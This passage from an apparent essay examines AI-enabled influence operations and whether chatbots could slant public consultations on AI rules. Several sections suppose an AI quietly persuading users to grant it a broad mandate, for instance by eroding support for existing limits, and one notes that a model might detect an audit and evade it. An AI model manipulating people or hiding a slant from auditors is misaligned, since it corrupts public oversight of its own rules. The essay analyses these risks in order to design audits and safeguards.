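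The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI inferred from this that the operators probably controlled the research centre and were not just employees or observers. The operators wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

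Other operators have been just as careless. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a case in which one user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and the accounts under investigation drafted internal performance reviews. OpenAI said in August 2026 that another investigation, which began with AI-written social media posts, had led it to a much broader Russian campaign built around a website of copied academic work.

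OpenAI thought a commercial firm was probably running the Iranian campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm from the logs. It also suspected a link between the Russian accounts and Politology, an influence network that grew out of the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

The evidence for that link was suggestive. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, explains that the operators often asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for stunts that others had already traced to Politology. Separately, outside investigators had found invoices in July showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The investigators did not establish whether those subscriptions belonged to the banned accounts. Checking that would presumably require the sellers' billing records.

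### How far the campaigns reached

People in Latin America had spotted some of the falsehoods months before OpenAI's report. In March, Lupa Media debunked a video about Ecuadorians being recruited to fight for Ukraine, and in May the Bolivian government denied a fake recording's claim that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. They could establish that the claims were false without knowing who had made them up. That information came only in October, from OpenAI's logs.

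OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 on a six-point impact scale and the Iranian articles 4. CyberScoop notes that few campaigns get above 2. The Iranian operators' batches of social media comments drew little response and scored only 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian campaign scored so highly partly because a politician reacted to it. The operators reported impersonating an education authority in Peru and getting schools to hold events featuring a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for the nationalist's admirers. The press coverage was real, although OpenAI warned that the operators exaggerated in their reports and took credit for other people's work.

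These ratings measure how visible a campaign becomes in public life, not how many people changed their minds. Nobody surveyed the audiences before and after. A hoax that forces a government to issue a denial gets a high rating even if everyone believes the denial. A chatbot that slightly favoured a broad mandate in millions of private conversations would provoke no denials, so it could get a very low rating even if it shifted opinion across the whole pool by five points.

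The Russian operators' budget is unknown, but they clearly still needed staff despite using AI. They paid researchers, who produced most of the centre's material themselves, and OpenAI said that AI had only made some of the work easier. The Iranian operators probably gained more from AI. Linvill thinks that a few years earlier they would have struggled to write English that editors found authentic.

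### Who could see what

How much anyone could learn about these campaigns depended on which records they held. The table's last column adds a hypothetical case in which a popular chatbot itself favours a broad mandate.

| | Reddit experiment | Russian and Iranian campaigns | Chatbot that favours a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | A comment in a thread | An article, a post or a recording | Their own conversations |
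| Website or publisher | Accounts and their posting history | Accounts, or emails from a supposed journalist | Nothing, unless users repost the answers |
| AI provider | Prompts sent to models it hosts | Prompts, drafts and reports to superiors | All the conversations it keeps, plus instructions and training records |

In ordinary covert campaigns, different companies often hold different parts of the evidence. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the company found ChatGPT accounts writing articles and comments about American and British elections. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites that carried the articles. After OpenAI shared what it knew, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian operation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that its investigations benefit greatly from other people's work.

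Operators can also divide their work between several AI models, so that each provider sees only part of the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that some already appear to do this. The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers sends no prompts to an AI company.

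Outsiders could check part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, but journalists identified some of them. According to NPR, NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors on the website Middle East Monitor. Readers can confirm that such articles were published and that the people named as authors apparently do not exist. But the public has to trust OpenAI's claim that someone in Iran prepared the articles with ChatGPT, because the evidence is in the company's logs.

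### When the persuader is the provider's own model

OpenAI is fairly easy to believe when it exposes foreign propagandists, because it gains from catching them. It would have much less reason to announce that its own chatbot had been making the public more favourable to a broad mandate.

Most of the clues in these cases would also be missing if a chatbot had acquired a preference in training. The operators gave themselves away because they had to pretend to be other people, hide where they were and account to their bosses for their time. The chatbot would do none of this, so there would be no fake accounts for Reddit to close and no progress reports for a superior. Its users would know which product they were talking to, and many would have asked for its opinion.

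Covert campaigns already target public opinion about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. But OpenAI has a large commercial stake in the same debates, and if its own model slanted them, the company would hold the evidence needed to investigate it.

One reply is that this evidence could be better than anything investigators had in the other cases. OpenAI could see the Russian operators' preparations but had to look outside its own systems for the results. A provider whose own chatbot delivers the arguments may have a record of each one, who received it and what they replied. If independent auditors could inspect those records, they might quite easily find a slant that no user had noticed.

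Suppose auditors compare a model's answers about the mandate before and after an update, and the share giving the benefits more space than the dangers rises from 50 to 53 percent. By the formula from the worked example, auditors need about 4,400 conversations from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A pollster needs far more interviews to detect a one-point shift in opinion.

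Logs might reveal a slant that outsiders would miss when testing the chatbot from a new account, such as one that appears only in long conversations or with users whose earlier chats the system remembers. But people may ask different questions after an update because the news has changed. Auditors would need to allow for this, for instance by putting the same recorded questions to both versions.

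They would also find only changes between versions. If every version had leaned the same way, comparing them would not reveal the slant, and there is no agreed neutral answer to measure against. The logs would not show whether the company had wanted the slant.

Access is the main difficulty. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the Reddit comments because the comments had been public from the start, but no company could release its users' private conversations in the same way. Users delete chats, and companies may erase old ones for good privacy reasons, so the records may be gone by the time someone becomes suspicious. A company that chose the sample itself could also leave out the worst examples. Organisers of a panel would therefore have to settle in advance how long the company keeps the relevant conversations, who draws the sample, and how auditors protect the people in it.

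### The campaigns nobody has found

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that were discovered. The Zurich researchers disclosed their own experiment, and the Russian operators described their work to an OpenAI product while OpenAI was looking for people like them. Persuaders who did neither would be much harder to find, and they may differ from these groups in important ways.

The known cases could be misleading. Suppose that 80 of 100 covert campaigns are careless, and investigators have a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The other 20 are careful, and investigators have a 5 percent chance of finding each of those. On average, they find 40 careless campaigns and one careful one. They might conclude that only about 2 percent of campaigns are careful, when the true share is 20 percent. Almost a third of the 59 campaigns they miss are careful.

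This affects how to read *Cheap Tricks*, in which Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, finds that documented AI campaigns have had limited success in reaching real audiences. That may well be true of the documented campaigns. Undiscovered ones could be more effective because their operators are more skilful, or less effective because a campaign that reaches many people is more likely to be noticed. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without an independent way of finding hidden campaigns.

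Past failures are little reassurance that influence campaigns will keep failing. Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR (2025) that they can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. These investigations look for customers who misuse ChatGPT. Even far more thorough investigations of this kind could still miss a slant in ChatGPT's own answers, because the customers receiving those answers would have done nothing wrong.

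## AI companies' public consultations: when the pool already uses the system it judges

A slant in a chatbot's answers would matter most if its users were also helping to choose its rules. AI companies have already asked members of the public to help choose such rules, and these consultations are the closest thing so far to a vote on an AI mandate. No AI system is known to have tried to sway a consultation, and doing so would have achieved little because each company remained free to ignore the result.

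### Rules from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited people online to help pick rules for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by rules Anthropic already used. After moderation, 275 statements from the public remained.

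Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a score:

Consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports 75 principles in the result and 58 in the company's version. About half the concepts overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

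Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution to compare them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic had made no binding commitment to use the public's rules in its products, although one clause later helped train a model the company released.

The scoring method would have made it hard to add a controversial rule. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs about 85 percent in each to pass, so one with 60 percent support would need another 25 points. Removing a popular rule would have been much easier. A limit on the AI with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other scores 0.765. If the cut-off stayed fixed, a fall of 2.5 points in each group would take the limit below it, although the cut-off would have moved with the scores of other statements. An AI that wanted more freedom would therefore do better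 to make people slightly less sure about existing limits than to promote new permissions.

Nobody would have noticed a fall this small. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average, so chance alone could easily have changed a group's level of agreement by more than 2.5 points.

### Rankings from 19 countries

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentioned that the company was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on an exercise of about the same size. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, and all had to be able to read English.

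Each participant read 5 to 20 chatbot requests on subjects where people disagree about the best response, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did this without reading the Model Spec. GPT-4o wrote one of the answers, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of opinions. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time.

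Where they disagreed, a researcher or a reasoning model proposed changes to the document. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The 80 percent figure could mean that OpenAI correctly understood what people want. But it would also be high if years of using ChatGPT had taught people to like the way it answers. OpenAI also cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how its model interpreted the Model Spec.

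Using a model to interpret the public's answers also makes it possible to influence the result without persuading anyone. If the model that looks for disagreements tends to miss complaints about AI having too much freedom, those complaints may never become proposals. OpenAI found that the results of its automated method could change with the choice of model. Its staff reviewed the proposals, so they could still catch such a slant, but they might not notice a missing proposal.

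### Larger surveys in 2026

The public had no comparable role in the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as the company's own vision of how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic disclosed this input, and there is no sign that the models used it to seek more freedom. But a system that helps draft its own rules can influence them much more directly than by persuading the public.

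Anthropic has since reported on much larger surveys. Its *Inviting hard questions* (2026) describes one of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, conducted through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, by Editor J, says the tool is based on Claude and the interviews took place during a week in December 2025. A system that conducts interviews could influence people while asking for their opinions, for example through its choice of follow-up questions.

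The other survey, the Anthropic Public Record, also reached people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI and their opinions on regulation. Neither survey asked people to write or approve rules for a model.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was investing in collective alignment to help keep people in control of how AI behaves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of people still make many of the important decisions about how AI systems are built. Besides the written rules, the decisions it lists include which data to collect and what to reward in training. A company could therefore accept a panel's constitution in full and still shape the model's behaviour in other ways.

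### What it costs to reach people who are already there

A popular chatbot already has the attention that an outside campaign would have to buy. If someone asks it how AI companies test their products, it can add a favourable sentence to its answer for a tiny fraction of a cent. Hiding the panel members' names therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of each contact, although it still greatly increases the number of people the chatbot has to convert.

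Getting a chance to make the argument is harder. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for.

Suppose someone has 20 conversations a week with a chatbot, or about 1,000 a year. At these rates, about 60 would touch on politics or social issues and five on elections, and the chance that the person asked how to vote even once would be about one in ten. This helps to explain why Kalla's covert chatbot had so little effect. But Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for conversations about AI, and people may ask a chatbot about its own abilities and limits much more often than about a minimum wage.

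Heavy use of AI is also less common than the total number of users might suggest. In the Public Record, about 6 percent of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal purposes. If a slant raised support in this group by 10 points and affected nobody else, support in the whole population would rise by 0.6 points.

### A lean that nobody asked for

A model can acquire a political slant that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that its two small models both answered survey questions more like liberals than like conservatives. The differences were small but statistically significant. Changing the constitution did not noticeably affect this tilt, even though the public's version stressed balance and impartiality. The tilt presumably came from something the models had in common, such as the text or human feedback used to train them.

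A second result is closer to the question of a mandate. Huang and colleagues asked both models about principles that appeared only in the public's constitution. Answers from the model trained on those principles tended to support them, while the other model's answers tended to disagree, with one stating that it did not make value judgements. These are only a handful of examples, from questions written to bring out differences, but they suggest that a model trained on a set of rules may give answers supporting those rules to the people deciding whether to change them.

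The evidence that such leans affect users is mixed. In the election experiment by Potter and colleagues, models that nobody had designed to persuade weakened some Trump supporters' support for him, but Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed people's views even though it was built to argue. Neither experiment tested whether a model's lean changes what people think about the model's own rules. Anthropic had nearly everything it needed for such a test in 2023. It had two models that differed only in their constitutions, and it paid people to talk to them. It asked them which answers they preferred but did not measure whether their opinions about AI had changed.

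A system with an unintended lean would give the same slanted answer whether or not anyone was about to vote. But if training has shaped a system to pursue a broad mandate, or a company has told it to, the slant may grow when it would make more difference. Users can't tell these cases apart from a single conversation, because they would see the same favourable sentence in both. A poll can't distinguish them either, because the sentence would have the same effect on opinion.

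Auditors could test whether a model answers questions about AI rules differently when the user might serve on a panel. They could ask it the same questions thousands of times, telling it in half the cases that the user might serve next week. If the share of answers favouring a broad mandate rose from 50 to 55 percent, about 1,600 answers in each half would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

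A positive result would be strong evidence that the model responds to the vote, though it might just be giving a prospective panel member a fuller answer. A negative result would be less informative, because a capable model might detect the test, or training might have rewarded the same slant in every conversation. Whether the slant is intended affects whom to blame and how to fix the model, but an unintended slant can sway a panel just as much.

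### Was the 2023 consultation robust?

Ovadya and colleagues offer the Democracy Levels framework for assessing such exercises. At level 0 a company decides alone, and at level 1 the public's input informs its decision. At level 2 the public produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the company rejects it under rules set beforehand. Decisions are binding from level 3. At level 4 certain events trigger a binding process automatically, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

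They put Anthropic's 2023 exercise at about level 1. A binding mandate would need at least level 3, where influencing the participants would be worth far more.

The framework also covers whether a process is good enough for the power it has. Its robustness criteria cover how vulnerable the process is to poor conditions, broken assumptions, strategic behaviour, manipulation, and false claims, such as a false claim of manipulation.

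Anthropic's assumption that screening participants would not bias the sample too much looks doubtful. The organisers admitted only people familiar with generative AI, because some people in trial runs had been confused and submitted statements that made no sense. Huang and colleagues justified the assumption with a survey that found 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, which is a much stricter test.

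The organisers' questions mentioned ChatGPT and not Claude, so they selected people who had heard a lot about AI in general. A similar filter today could select people who use the system they are judging. Suppose 60 percent of the population uses a chatbot, and its slant has raised its users' support for a broad mandate from 45 to 50 percent. On a panel of 101 drawn from the whole population, expected support is 48 percent and the mandate has a 34 percent chance of winning. If a filter raises the share of users on the panel to 90 percent, expected support is 49.5 percent and the chance is 46 percent.

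The exercise had some protection against manipulation by participants. The organisers removed invalid participants and moderated the statements, and the 30-vote requirement slowed any attempt to flood the site with new statements. These measures would not detect an opinion that someone had picked up from a chatbot months earlier. OpenAI's account of its 2025 exercise doesn't describe a check for this either.

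Anthropic did best at letting people check false claims. It published the anonymised votes, its code and a list of its subjective decisions, so anyone who suspected a miscount could repeat the calculation. But if someone had claimed that AI systems had already shaped the participants' opinions, nobody could have used the votes to prove or disprove it. After a close vote on a real mandate, the losing side could make the same accusation, and even an honest company could not clear itself.

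Ovadya and colleagues' own example has this gap too. They fill in an assessment for an imaginary British citizens' assembly on how to deal with AI persuasion. Under robustness, they consider manipulation of recruitment, but not whether an AI might already have persuaded the members.

### Defences that have to start early

Organisers could reserve some seats for people who don't use the system. Suppose users' support has risen from 45 to 50 percent and non-users' support is still 45 percent. A panel of 101 users would have a 50 percent chance of approving the mandate. If 30 of the seats went to non-users, the chance would fall to 38 percent.

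The trouble is that non-users differ from users in other ways. In the Public Record, 70 percent of people who didn't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54 percent of those who used it at work every day. People who used AI every day at work and at home were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Anthropic thinks these differences probably reflect, at least in part, the outlook of early adopters.

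If non-users' support in the example were 35 percent instead of 45, the mandate's chance would fall from 38 to 18 percent. The choice of how many non-users to include could therefore affect the verdict more than the persuasion it was meant to counter. The most defensible choice is to match their share of the population, and to set the number before anyone knows which side it would help. Anthropic's trial runs suggest that non-users may also need more explanation before they can take part, which would give more influence to whoever provides it.

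Giving a random group of people a different model for several months would provide the comparison needed to attribute a change in opinion to the model. But another company's model might lean the same way. If one model raised support by five points and the other by four, the comparison would show a difference of only one point. Adding a group that discussed only unrelated subjects with a chatbot would help to measure the effect the two models share.

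A company could run a more precise test by using Anthropic's method of training two otherwise identical models and changing only how one talks about its own rules. The consultations so far have been too small for this. With 1,000 people split evenly between two models, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. They would need about 4,300 people per group to detect a difference of three points.

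Surveys before and after a model's release need large samples too, and the Public Record shows that a company can afford them. Its stated margin of error is 0.6 points, which implies that two surveys of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 1.2 points. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey and treats the first one as a baseline. But many Americans had been using chatbots for years by late 2025, so the baseline includes any influence the chatbots had already had. Companies also update their models often, and a six-week survey like this one could easily overlap with an update.

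Auditing what a model says about its own rules is easier, since auditors can write the questions themselves. But they might miss a slant that appears only in ordinary use, and real conversations on the subject may be rare. If users asked how to vote on a mandate as rarely as they asked Claude how to vote in general, auditors would have to search 44 million conversations to find 4,400 examples. Auditors would also need the company's permission or a legal right to see those conversations, since the company holds them.

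Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own standards won't reassure rivals and governments. The same objection applies to an audit before a vote, so the panel's organisers should choose the auditors and the questions. With that kind of access, auditors might find out whether anyone at the company had asked for the system to be slanted. To estimate how many votes the slant had changed, they would still need a comparison group set up months before the draw.
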